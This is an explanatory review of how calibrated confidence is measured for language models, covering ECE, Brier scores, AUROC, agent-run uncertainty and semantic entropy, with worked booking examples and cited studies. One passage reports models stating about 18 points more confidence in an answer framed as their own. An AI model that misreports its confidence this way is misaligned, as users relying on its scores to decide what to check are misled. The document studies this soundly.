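# Measuring calibrated confidence in free-text answers and agent tasks

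## Calibration on tests with a fixed set of answers

A language model generates text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picking one, adding it to the text and repeating. Its answers read equally smoothly whether they are right or wrong, so users need another signal to know which ones to check. A probability attached to each answer can provide that signal if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, about 90% of those it gives with 90% confidence are right, and so on. The idea is much older than language models; Glenn Brier published the best-known score for probability forecasts in a weather journal in 1950.

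Calibration is a property of a set of predictions. One wrong answer given at 70% confidence is little evidence of miscalibration, but getting only forty right out of a hundred answers given at that confidence is considerable evidence. To measure calibration, an evaluator needs a confidence for each answer and a judgment of whether the answer was correct. Multiple-choice tests provide both with little work, so they are the natural place to see how the measurement works in the simplest case.

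### Ten predictions and three scores

Suppose a model answers ten questions and attaches a confidence to each answer.

| Question | Confidence | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | right | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.9 | right | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.9 | right | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.9 | wrong | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.7 | right | 0.09 |
| 6 | 0.7 | right | 0.09 |
| 7 | 0.7 | right | 0.09 |
| 8 | 0.7 | wrong | 0.49 |
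| 9 | 0.5 | wrong | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.5 | wrong | 0.25 |

The model is right six times out of ten, with a mean confidence of 0.74. The signed gap is mean confidence minus accuracy, here +0.14, and a positive value means overconfidence.

Expected calibration error (ECE) looks more closely. It sorts the predictions into groups of similar confidence, called bins, and averages the distance between confidence and accuracy over the bins, weighting each by its share of the predictions:

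$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\,\bigr|$$

At 0.9 confidence, the model is right 75% of the time, a distance of 0.15. At 0.7 it is also right 75% of the time, a distance of 0.05, and at 0.5 it is never right, a distance of 0.50. So ECE = 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.18. Because ECE uses absolute values, the slight underconfidence at 0.7 adds to the score, as does the overconfidence at 0.9 and 0.5.

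The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

The last column of the table adds up to 2.10, so the Brier score is 0.21. Lower scores are better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it believes.

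AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. The table contains 6 × 4 = 24 such pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 15 of them, equal confidence in 6 and lower confidence in 3, which gives (15 + 3)/24 = 0.75. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so dividing them all by ten would leave it at 0.75, even though the new confidences would imply that almost every answer was wrong.

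Suppose a second model gives the same ten answers but attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every one. Six of the ten are right, so its ECE is zero, but its confidence can't show a reader which four to distrust, and its AUROC is 0.5, the level of chance. It has a better ECE than the first model but a worse Brier score, 0.24 against 0.21. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about constant predictions and traces the Brier score's behaviour to a decomposition that Allan Murphy published in 1973. The score equals a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for sorting cases into groups with different success rates, plus a term that depends only on the overall success rate. For the first model, shown in the table, this comes to 0.06 − 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.21. For the constant model, the penalty and the credit are both zero, which leaves 0.24.

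The last term causes trouble when people compare Brier scores across tests or models. Someone who guesses at random among four options and reports 25% confidence each time gets 0.1875, a better score than the model in the table, even though that model is right more than twice as often. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) points out that the Brier score rewards uniformly low confidence when nearly all the answers are wrong.

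ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, use the 0.1875 of the honest guesser as their baseline for 15 commercial models on 200 private four-option questions, and five of the models do worse. Their headline, that the most accurate model is not the best calibrated, needs some care. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and the one they call best calibrated, Claude Opus 4.6, both have a Brier score of 0.103, and Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories of question. A low Brier score can come from good discrimination as much as from good calibration. The other end of their ranking is harder to argue with: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, with many wrong answers at 80% confidence or more.

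ECE has a different weakness in that its value depends on the choice of bins. Putting all ten predictions from the table into one bin lowers the ECE from 0.18 to 0.14, because the underconfidence at 0.7 then cancels some of the overconfidence elsewhere. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) reports underestimates of this kind even with 15 bins. Narrow bins inflate ECE because each holds few predictions. If a bin holds four predictions at 0.9, its accuracy can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, so even a perfectly calibrated model would show a gap of at least 0.10. ECE takes absolute values, so these chance gaps don't average out. In simulations fitted to image classifiers, *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the number of bins that gives the least bias depends on the sample size, and that bins with equal numbers of predictions generally do better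 than bins of equal width.

Language models make this worse when they write their confidence as a number, because they favour a few round ones. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a confidence from 0 to 100 and found that each model's three favourite values covered between 78% and 92% of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly 100 on 68% of questions, and was right on 79% of those. Most bins are then nearly empty, and the ECE depends mostly on two or three of them. Large differences in ECE remain whichever number of bins is used. *Beyond the Final Layer* recomputed its results with between 5 and 25 bins, and its two models were always much worse calibrated in other languages than in English. But a difference of one or two hundredths between two papers could come from the choice of bins alone.

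### Reading a confidence off a lettered question

On a multiple-choice test, an evaluator can get a model's confidence without asking the model to state it. The evaluator writes the question and the lettered options, ends the prompt with "Answer:" and reads the probabilities that the model assigns to the next token. If "B" gets 0.8 and the other letters share the rest, the model's answer is B and its confidence is 0.8. This works because the whole answer is a single token, so no other probabilities are needed.

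An early paper, *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020), found that T5, a Google model that beat GPT-3 on some question-answering sets, was poorly calibrated over its candidate answers. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) tested models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters on every multiple-choice task in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, and on four other sets, including MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects. The largest models were roughly calibrated, even on TruthfulQA, which is built around popular misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt began with a few solved examples.

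Calibration depended heavily on the question format. It was worse in BIG-Bench's default layout, where the model has to write out the chosen option in full, than when the model answered with a letter. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" lowered both accuracy and calibration. The 52-billion-parameter model avoided that option, and giving it twenty solved examples did not fix this. A model can choose among ordinary options by comparing them, but "none of the above" requires it to judge whether each option is true at all, as free text always does. The same model did better when it was shown one proposed answer and asked whether it was true or false. It was then well calibrated except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

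All this concerned pretrained models, which have learned only to predict text. Developers then train them further to be useful in conversation, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which pushes a model towards the kind of answer people prefer. This can damage calibration. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the pretrained GPT-4 as highly calibrated on part of MMLU, and shows its calibration deteriorating significantly after post-training. The pattern has held in newer open models. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six of them on MMLU before and after instruction tuning. Accuracy rose in all six while the average ECE went from about 0.06 to 0.22. In the smallest Gemma 3 model they tested, accuracy went from 49% to 58% and ECE from 0.06 to 0.42. (They score the probabilities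 of all four options, where Kadavath and colleagues compute ECE from the top option alone, so the two papers' figures do not compare directly.)

Pretraining penalises a model according to the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. This is also a proper scoring rule, so a model that puts 0.9 on B in cases where B is right 60% of the time has a higher average loss than one that puts 0.6 on it. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, argue that pretraining should therefore remove any miscalibration that is easy for the model to correct. Reinforcement learning instead rewards good answers. If B has a 60% chance of being right and every other option has less, the policy with the highest expected reward always answers B. Training then pushes the probability of the token "B" towards 1 although the question is as uncertain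 as before, so that probability no longer estimates the chance that B is correct.

A miscalibrated RLHF model may still hold the information needed for calibrated confidence. Kadavath and colleagues took an RLHF model that looked badly miscalibrated and raised its temperature to 2.5, which means dividing the logarithms of the probabilities by 2.5 and rescaling them to add up to one. Between two options, 99% against 1% becomes about 86% against 14%. This adjustment largely repaired calibration on three tests. When every question has two options, it cannot change which of two answers has the higher confidence, even if they answer different questions. The repair therefore suggests that RLHF had made the model's confidences too extreme but left much of their ordering intact. Kadavath and colleagues also warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might damage calibration in ways that changing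 the temperature could not fix.

Developers of commercial models often withhold token probabilities, so many evaluators now use stated confidence, a number the model writes down when asked. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered study of 11 models that used this method, mostly on fixed-answer tests. Mean confidence was 88% and accuracy 79%, a signed gap of +9 percentage points. The models were overconfident on hard logic questions from the American law school admission test, and nearly all of them were underconfident on easy science trivia. Pooling easy and hard questions can hide both errors completely. If the answers given at 90% confidence are right 98% of the time on easy questions and 82% of the time on hard ones, an even mix of the two looks perfectly calibrated. A model's calibration on one set of questions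 therefore may not carry over to another.

Developers seldom publish calibration figures. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed the reports for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures.

### What the format supplies for free

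A lettered question hands the evaluator four things:

- a finite set of answers that exclude one another, so that their probabilities can add up to one
- exactly one correct answer
- a label that is cheap and certain, because comparing two letters settles the matter
- one decision per question, so that a single confidence covers everything the model did

Many uses of language models are now very different from tests with a fixed set of answers. An agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions, such as searching the web or running code, and reading the results. A step is one action and its result. A run, which the papers usually call a trajectory, is one complete attempt at the task, from instruction to end.

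Free-text questions have no fixed list of mutually exclusive answers and no single correct wording. In an example from Nakkiran and colleagues, probability is split between "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" until someone groups answers by meaning. Checking the answers also takes more than comparing option letters. A plan can be good in many different ways, and often nobody can label it right or wrong without carrying it out. With tool actions, one decision becomes a sequence in which each decision depends on the results of the last. The evaluator may therefore have to wait until the end of the run to judge a step, and must also decide when to measure confidence.

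### Three meanings of honest uncertainty

People who ask a model for honest uncertainty may want any of three properties. The first is calibration, which means that the model's stated confidence matches how often its answers are right. The second is that the stated confidence matches the model itself, either how often it would give the same answer if asked again or what its internal state encodes about its chance of being right. The third is discrimination, which means that the stated confidence helps tell good answers from bad ones.

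A model can have one of these without the others. The model that always said 0.6 matched outcomes, but its confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Another model might give the same wrong answer in 95 of 100 attempts and report 95% confidence, which accurately describes its own behaviour but is badly miscalibrated. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe, stated confidence depends both on whether the model internally registers its uncertainty and on whether it puts that uncertainty into words correctly. A poor ECE is not enough to tell which of the two went wrong.

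Models can misreport their confidence. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense showed six models identical answers, presented either as the model's own reply or as the user's suggestion. On average, the models stated confidence 18 percentage points higher when the answer was presented as their own. Because the question and answer were the same in both cases, at least one of the two percentages must reflect something besides how likely the answer is to be right.

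How much miscalibration matters depends on how the confidence scores are used. A reviewer with time to check ten answers in a hundred can check the ten with the lowest scores, and these would be the same ten if every score were too high by the same amount. But a rule such as "proceed without review above 95%" requires the scores to be accurate.

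## Choosing the event the probability is about

Suppose a traveller in Edinburgh tells an agent, "Book me a morning flight to London next Friday, nothing too expensive." The agent searches, buys a £140 ticket on the 7:10 to Stansted and reports that it is 80% sure. Nobody can check that figure yet, because it does not refer to a specific claim that could turn out true or false. The task involved more than answering a multiple-choice question, and the traveller never said which London airports were acceptable, how early the flight could leave or how much it could cost.

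### Five events in one booking

The 80% could refer to at least five events. The last column of the table supposes how each one turned out.

| Event | What settles it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence is true: "This is the cheapest flight that morning" | The fares on sale at that moment | True |
| An action is right: buying the ticket without asking which airport | A judgment about what the agent should have done at that point | Wrong |
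| This attempt succeeds | The test for the task, such as "any London airport, before noon, under £150" | Success |
| A fresh attempt by the same model would succeed | Many repeats from the same starting point | 70% succeed |
| The traveller is satisfied | The traveller, who has a meeting near Heathrow | Not satisfied |

The choice of event changes how well calibrated an agent appears to be. Suppose it assigns 80% confidence to each of a hundred bookings, of which 80 pass the automatic test and 60 satisfy the traveller. Its signed gap is zero if the event is passing the test and +20 percentage points if the event is satisfying the traveller. The row about the action also depends on which of several rules is used to label single steps.

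The probability that this attempt is correct is easy to confuse with the probability that a fresh attempt would be. Most calibration research scores confidence against the correctness of the one response the model produced. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead scores it against the model's success rate on the question, estimated from 100 sampled responses. The two targets are the same for a program that always gives the same output, but they can differ for language models, which usually sample their answers. When Yang and colleagues gave trivia questions to Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, its success rates on the questions where a single sampled response was wrong ranged from 0 to 1.

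Take a question that a model gets right 70% of the time. The ideal forecast for a fresh attempt is 0.7. For a response that already exists the ideal forecast is 1 or 0, because that response is either right or wrong. A forecaster who says 0.7 has an expected squared error of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 against single responses, and an error of zero against the success rate. Yang and colleagues prove that the two Brier scores always differ by the variance of correctness. Writing $\mu_i$ for the success rate on question $i$:

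$$\text{Brier}_{\text{fresh attempt}} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{Brier}_{\text{this response}}\bigr] - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mu_i(1-\mu_i)$$

The difference matters most to someone deciding how many attempts to pay for. The chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds is $1-(1-\mu)^k$, so a forecast of $\mu$ gives a forecast for any $k$. Yang and colleagues tested two forecasters with the model Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. The first had perfect information about whether a single sampled response was right. Its mean squared error rose from 0.054 for one attempt to 0.154 for 64, because if that response was wrong, it predicted failure for any number of attempts. The second was a small classifier that estimated the success rate from the model's internal activations, and its error fell from 0.047 to 0.013 over the same range. The traveller, who is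 paying for one ticket, mainly needs the probability that the booking on the screen is right, and the success rate of other bookings the agent might have made is of little use.

### The information behind a forecast

Even after the event is fixed, its probability changes as the agent gathers information. Suppose the agent has a 60% chance of making a successful booking when it first reads the request. It then searches for fares, and half the time it finds a cheap flight at a good hour, which raises the chance of success to 90%. Otherwise the chance falls to 30%. Since 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6, the forecasts before and after the search can both be perfectly calibrated, yet the expected Brier score falls from 0.24 before the search to 0.15 after it. That improvement comes entirely from the search results, so a comparison between two forecasting methods means little if one ran later than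 the other.

Lin and colleagues therefore define an agent's success forecast relative to its history, meaning all the actions and results so far, and ask for calibration at each point in the run separately. Questions answered without tools need the same care. The usual prompts show the model its answer and ask how likely that answer is to be right, so Yang and colleagues had to rewrite them to show only the question.

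### Adding up uncertainty over a run

The booking can go wrong for reasons unrelated to the agent's choices. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives a formulation that covers the whole run. It begins with a task specification $E_0$ and the user's request $O_0$. At each turn $i$, the agent takes an action $A_i$, such as a search or a question, and receives an observation $O_i$, such as a list of fares or the user's reply. The environment state $E_i$ contains the interaction log, which the agent can read in full, and the state of outside systems such as the airline's database, which the agent can see only through its tools.

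The action depends on the previous state and observation, and the observation depends on the action and the current state. Oh and colleagues then apply a measure of uncertainty $U$, typically entropy, which is zero when one outcome is certain and one bit when two outcomes are equally likely. The entropy of a sequence equals the entropy of its first item plus that of each later item given everything before it, so the total for a run of $T$ turns is a sum:

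$$U(\text{run}) = \underbrace{U(E_0, O_0)}_{\text{task and request}} + \sum_{i=1}^{T}\Bigl[\underbrace{U(A_i \mid E_{i-1}, O_{i-1})}_{\text{action}} + \underbrace{U(O_i \mid A_i, E_i)}_{\text{observation}}\Bigr]$$

The state adds no term of its own because, in this formulation, a fixed rule updates it.

With one question, one answer and no tools, the sum reduces to $U(O_0) + U(A_1 \mid O_0)$. Most research on single answers measures only $U(A_1 \mid O_0)$, the uncertainty of the answer given the question. That is reasonable for "What is the capital of France?", but for the booking it leaves out the vagueness of the request and anything the fare search or the traveller might send back.

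The sum accounts well for the sources of uncertainty, but it is not a probability of success. If two flights suit the traveller equally well and the agent picks each half the time, the choice adds one bit of uncertainty but no risk of failure. Oh and colleagues list this as an open problem. The request term has a similar weakness, because the entropy of $O_0$ measures how much requests vary, and people can word a clear request in many ways. Oh and colleagues also require only that successful runs have lower uncertainty on average than failed ones, which is closer to discrimination than to calibration.

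Their measurements show how far current methods are from computing the full sum. On τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which a second model plays the customer, they averaged the action uncertainty over each run and left out the other terms. AUROC for predicting success or failure ranged from 0.47 to 0.69 across two models, two kinds of task and three ways of measuring uncertainty. Adding the observation terms is not straightforward, because the probabilities that the agent's model assigned to the customer's messages differed markedly from those of the model that wrote them.

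Lin and colleagues sort the sources of uncertainty by what an agent can do about each. Applied to the booking, their five sources look like this:

| Source | Example | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity in the task | London has several airports | Ask the user |
| Missing knowledge | The agent does not know the airline's baggage rules | Look them up, or hand over to someone else |
| Unreliable tools | The search returns an old fare | Repeat the query or check another source |
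| Earlier errors | The agent misread "next Friday" and searched the wrong week | Replan or go back |
| Errors shared between agents | A second agent approves the booking after misreading the date in the same way | Weigh the claims and keep dissenting views |

### Ignorance, ambiguity and chance

The top two rows come from an older division between *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and can be reduced with more information, and *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from chance and cannot. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), a survey of the subject, illustrates the difference with a weather forecaster, who may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or may offer 20% as a best guess from little data. Many researchers also count ambiguity in the task as aleatoric.

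The usual measure considers every model that fits the data. It takes the average entropy of their individual predictions as the aleatoric part of the uncertainty and the disagreement between those predictions as the epistemic part. A fair coin and a trick coin that is equally likely to have two heads or two tails both come up heads with probability 0.5. For the fair coin, the whole bit of uncertainty is aleatoric. For the trick coin, one candidate model gives heads probability 1 and the other gives tails probability 1, so the whole bit is epistemic, and looking at the coin removes it. A deployed language model has a single set of weights, so there are no other models to compare it with. Lin and colleagues point out that treating it as the only candidate classifies all its uncertainty as aleatoric, including the part that comes from missing knowledge.

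Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that this two-way split does not serve agents that interact with people. One reason they give is that researchers define the terms differently. The trick coin has the highest possible epistemic uncertainty if it is measured by how much the candidate models disagree, but almost none if it is measured by how many remain, since only two do. They also cite tests in which estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, which makes them hard to tell apart in practice.

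Their more important argument is that conversation can change whether uncertainty is reducible. The agent cannot work out which airport the traveller wants from the request alone, so the uncertainty is irreducible. It becomes reducible when the agent can ask, and irreducible again if the traveller does not reply. Kirchhof and colleagues follow the engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who concluded in 2009 that the labels only reflect which uncertainties a modeller intends to reduce. Kirchhof and colleagues would rather see research on underspecified requests, follow-up questions and explaining in words what remains uncertain. Underspecification is common enough to deserve this research. In one collection of Google queries that they cite, 56% of the test questions were ambiguous.

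Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves part of this complaint. In Young's construction, all the training examples come from one region, where the labels are fair coin flips. In another region, the label always equals a hidden bit. No number of examples from the first region gives any information about the bit, so the disagreement term stays at one bit, but a single example from the other region removes it. This uncertainty is epistemic by the usual measure but not by the usual definition, "goes away with more training data". Young concludes that an uncertainty is reducible only relative to a particular way of getting information. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) also avoids calling the disagreement term epistemic, because nothing in the formula refers to learning or to new data. The booking has the same structure. An agent could read ten thousand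 fare listings without learning about the meeting near Heathrow, but it could find out by asking one question.

Lin and colleagues accept that the line between the two kinds of uncertainty blurs, for instance when an agent can repeat a query to an unreliable tool, but they keep the distinction because the two kinds call for different actions. An agent should ask about an ambiguous request and look up a missing fact, and a single low confidence score does not indicate which is needed. This seems right, and Young's proof does not rule it out, since "ask the user" and "search the web" are the kind of pairing Young has in mind. The labels matter less, and *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) would replace them with measures derived from a particular decision and its possible losses. If the agent has to book now and cannot ask or search, the source of its uncertainty may not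 matter.

Experiments can test whether agents can tell the sources of uncertainty apart. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) has a model write several clarified versions of a request and answer each one. If the answers are consistent within the "Heathrow" version and within the "Stansted" version but differ between the two, the request is ambiguous. If they vary within one version, the model is unsure for some other reason. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) does not label the source of uncertainty and has the agent ask only when it expects the reply to reduce uncertainty about the user's goal. Models do less well when left to choose for themselves. In *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025), they had to decide whether to retrieve documents, consult the user or reason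 further, and often failed to recognise which kind of uncertainty they faced.

Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had five models, including GPT-5.1, report two numbers at each step: confidence in the action and uncertainty about the request. When uncertainty about the request reached 0.5, the agent had to ask for clarification. Matsnev made half the requests vague by removing details. The agents were scored on F1, which combines the share of questions that were warranted with the share of vague requests that prompted a question. On simulated household tasks the average F1 was 0.68, 36% higher than the better of two methods that used a single confidence score. But an agent that always asked would get an F1 of 0.67 and an accuracy of only 50%, so accuracy is more informative here. Averaged over the five models, accuracy was 68% on the household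 tasks, where separating the two numbers helped, and 49% on shopping tasks, where the models judged the requests no better than chance.

### Outcomes that come in degrees

So far we have treated success as yes or no, but a booking can be partly right. *Improving the Calibration of Confidence Scores in Text Generation* (2025) notes that calibration is well defined for binary outcomes, but that generated text still needs an equivalent for continuous ones. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe the resulting ambiguity in *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models*. "80% confident" could mean an 80% chance that an answer is completely correct, or certainty that it is 80% correct.

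Suppose an evaluator gives a booking 0.2 points for each of five details it gets right: date, time, airport, price and baggage. Booking A is certain to get exactly three right. Booking B has a 60% chance of getting all five right and a 40% chance of getting none right.

| Forecast | Booking A | Booking B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of scoring at least 0.5 | 100% | 60% |
| Chance of scoring at least 0.8 | 0% | 60% |
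| Expected score | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Full distribution | 0.6 for certain | 1 with 60%, 0 with 40% |

A pass threshold restores a yes-or-no event, so all the ordinary scores can be used again. But a near miss then counts the same as a disaster, and moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 reverses which booking looks safer. An expected score uses partial credit but doesn't show the spread, so A and B look identical. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) takes this approach. It treats confidence as a predicted degree of correctness and puts the graded score where the Brier score and ECE normally have a 0 or a 1. A forecast of 0.6 then has an expected squared error of zero for A and 0.24 for B, even though 0.6 is the best single forecast for both.

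A full distribution keeps all this information but is harder to obtain and check. Huang and colleagues had models grade their own answers repeatedly, typically from 0 to 5, and treated the share of each grade as its probability. They computed an ECE for each grade and averaged these, weighted by how often each grade occurred. This average is reliable only with enough answers at every grade. It also ignores the order of the grades, so a model that is certain of a 4 when the true grade is 5 does no better than one that is certain of a 0. They therefore also reported the correlation between expected and actual scores.

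The richer forecast was not always better calibrated. On news summaries, repeated grading had an average error of 15.2%, compared with 78.5% for a self-evaluation baseline that gives a single confidence score. On questions whose answers are lists of names, repeated grading had the larger error, 42.8% compared with 25.2%. A traveller who will cancel any ticket to the wrong airport would also find the probability of that one mistake more useful than a distribution over total scores, in which a wrong airport and a missing suitcase count the same.

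## Grouping free-text answers by meaning

A free-text answer usually has several tokens, unlike an option letter. Its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it, so it measures how likely the model is to write those exact words. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France writes "Paris" 50% of the time, "It's Paris" 40% of the time and "London" 10% of the time. The model names Paris 90% of the time, but no single string has a probability above 50%. The gap grows with longer answers because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. A full sentence naming Paris can therefore have a tiny probability even if the model would never name another city.

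Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, use these figures to introduce semantic entropy, the entropy of a model's answers after grouping them into semantic classes, which are sets of answers that mean the same thing. The three strings have an entropy of 0.94 nats, and the two meanings have 0.33. (Entropy comes out in nats when the logarithms are natural ones, and one bit is 0.69 nats.)

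### From ten answers to one number

An evaluator computes semantic entropy by asking the model the same question several times, usually ten, at a temperature high enough for the answers to vary. Suppose the ten answers to "What is the capital of Australia?" are all worded differently, but six name Canberra, three name Sydney and one names Melbourne.

The evaluator then tests which answers mean the same thing. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "The capital is Canberra, an inland city" entails "The capital is Canberra", but the second doesn't entail the first. Two answers belong to the same class only if each entails the other. The test has to include the question, because the word "Canberra" alone is not a statement and entails nothing. Kuhn and colleagues used a version of DeBERTa, a small language model, trained to label pairs of sentences as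 entailment, contradiction or neutral. Comparing every pair of ten answers in both directions would take 90 tests, but the usual algorithm needs fewer because it takes the answers one at a time, compares each with only the first member of every existing class, and starts a new class if none matches.

Each class now needs a probability. If token probabilities are available, the evaluator adds up the probabilities of the answers in the class and divides by the total for all classes. It is common to replace each answer's probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities first, so that long answers do not count for less. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, note that this correction has had some success in practice but has little theory behind it. If the developer withholds token probabilities, the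 evaluator can count answers instead, which here gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Farquhar and colleagues found that counting worked about as well. The entropy is then

$$-\sum_c p(c)\ln p(c) = 0.6 \times 0.51 + 0.3 \times 1.20 + 0.1 \times 2.30 = 0.90 \text{ nats}$$

Treating every string as a separate answer would give an entropy of ln 10 = 2.30. If all ten answers named Canberra, the entropy would be zero. The original formula in *Semantic Uncertainty* averages −ln *p* over the classes with equal weight. This would give 1.34 for the ten answers in the example, so entropies from different papers are not always on the same scale.

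The same classes also provide an agreement confidence, the share of answers in the largest class, which is 0.6 here. Entropy also takes the other classes into account. If the four remaining answers had named four different cities, agreement confidence would still be 0.6 but entropy would rise to 1.23. Comparing 0.90 nats with a success rate requires a mapping from entropy to accuracy, fitted on graded answers, so most research on semantic entropy reports discrimination, as AUROC. Agreement confidence can be compared with a success rate directly, but it may not match accuracy. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) found class probabilities systematically miscalibrated at the usual fixed temperatures.

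### The original results and later ones

Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on OPT, a family of open models, using about 8,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and about 8,000 questions from CoQA, which supplies a passage containing the answers. With the 30-billion-parameter model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. On TriviaQA, ten samples contained 3.89 different meanings on average when the model's answer was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. Counting the meanings gave an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA but only 0.66 on CoQA. The best sampling temperature was 0.5. At lower temperatures the samples varied too little to show the alternatives, and at higher ones the answers were less accurate.

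Farquhar and colleagues extended this to six chat models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, which answered in whole sentences. Four of the five question sets covered trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine and school arithmetic, and the fifth came from Google searches. GPT-3.5 judged entailment and GPT-4 graded the answers. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over the 30 combinations of model and question set, compared with 0.691 for the entropy of the ungrouped strings, 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal activations.

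They looked only for confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change arbitrarily with the random seed. For instance, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model might sometimes name the right protein variant and sometimes a different one. They excluded consistent errors, such as misconceptions learned from training data.

Later tests have produced much more varied results. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) reports AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78 for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) reports an average of only 0.61 over 18 combinations of model and question set, half of them about images. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, semantic entropy did no better than chance. The results differ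 even on TriviaQA, where Li and colleagues report 0.73 to 0.78 and Hoche and colleagues report 0.58.

Much of this variation probably comes from the grouping step. When Hoche and colleagues replaced the entailment model with a comparison of their own and changed nothing else, the AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 0.58 to 0.84. A low score for semantic entropy may therefore mean that the answers were grouped incorrectly, so it is weak evidence that they lacked a usable signal.

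*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested semantic entropy and 15 other methods of detecting false answers on 17 datasets, which included summaries, code and tool calls. The ranking of the methods changed with the task and the model. Gathering the evidence often took most of the computation, which is a disadvantage for a method that needs ten answers to assess one.

### Ways of comparing answers

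Hoche and colleagues tested three common ways of comparing answers for weaknesses, using 1,000 constructed pairs of answers for each test. A good method would give a similarity near 1 to pairs with the same answer and a low similarity to contradictory pairs.

| Comparison | Kind of pair | Same answer? | Mean similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence embeddings | A correct answer and a copy with the key fact changed | No | 0.91 |
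| The model's own internal activations | "Paris is the capital." / "Madrid is the capital." | No | 0.87 |
| Entailment model | "It is Paris." / "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." | Yes | 0.29 |
| Entailment model | A full sentence and the bare name | Yes | 0.27 |

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts on similar subjects get similar embeddings. Two sentences about capitals get very similar embeddings even if one names Paris and the other Madrid, which is useful for a search engine but not for deciding whether two answers agree. Entailment models make the opposite mistake of separating answers that differ only in length or form. Each method was tested on pairs chosen to expose its own weakness, so the figures can't be used to rank the methods.

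Embeddings take little compute because each answer needs processing only once, but someone has to choose the similarity threshold above which two answers count as the same. *HEDGE* (2025), which deals with questions about images, picks the threshold that gives the highest AUROC. This requires answers already marked right or wrong. Grouping by entailment doesn't need those labels.

The evaluator can also show a general-purpose language model the question and two answers, and ask whether the first answer entails the second. Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 for their sentence-length answers because its judgments agreed well with human raters' judgments. For very short answers they preferred DeBERTa. Because DeBERTa missed more of the true matches, they relaxed the rule and counted two answers as the same if either entailed the other and neither contradicted the other.

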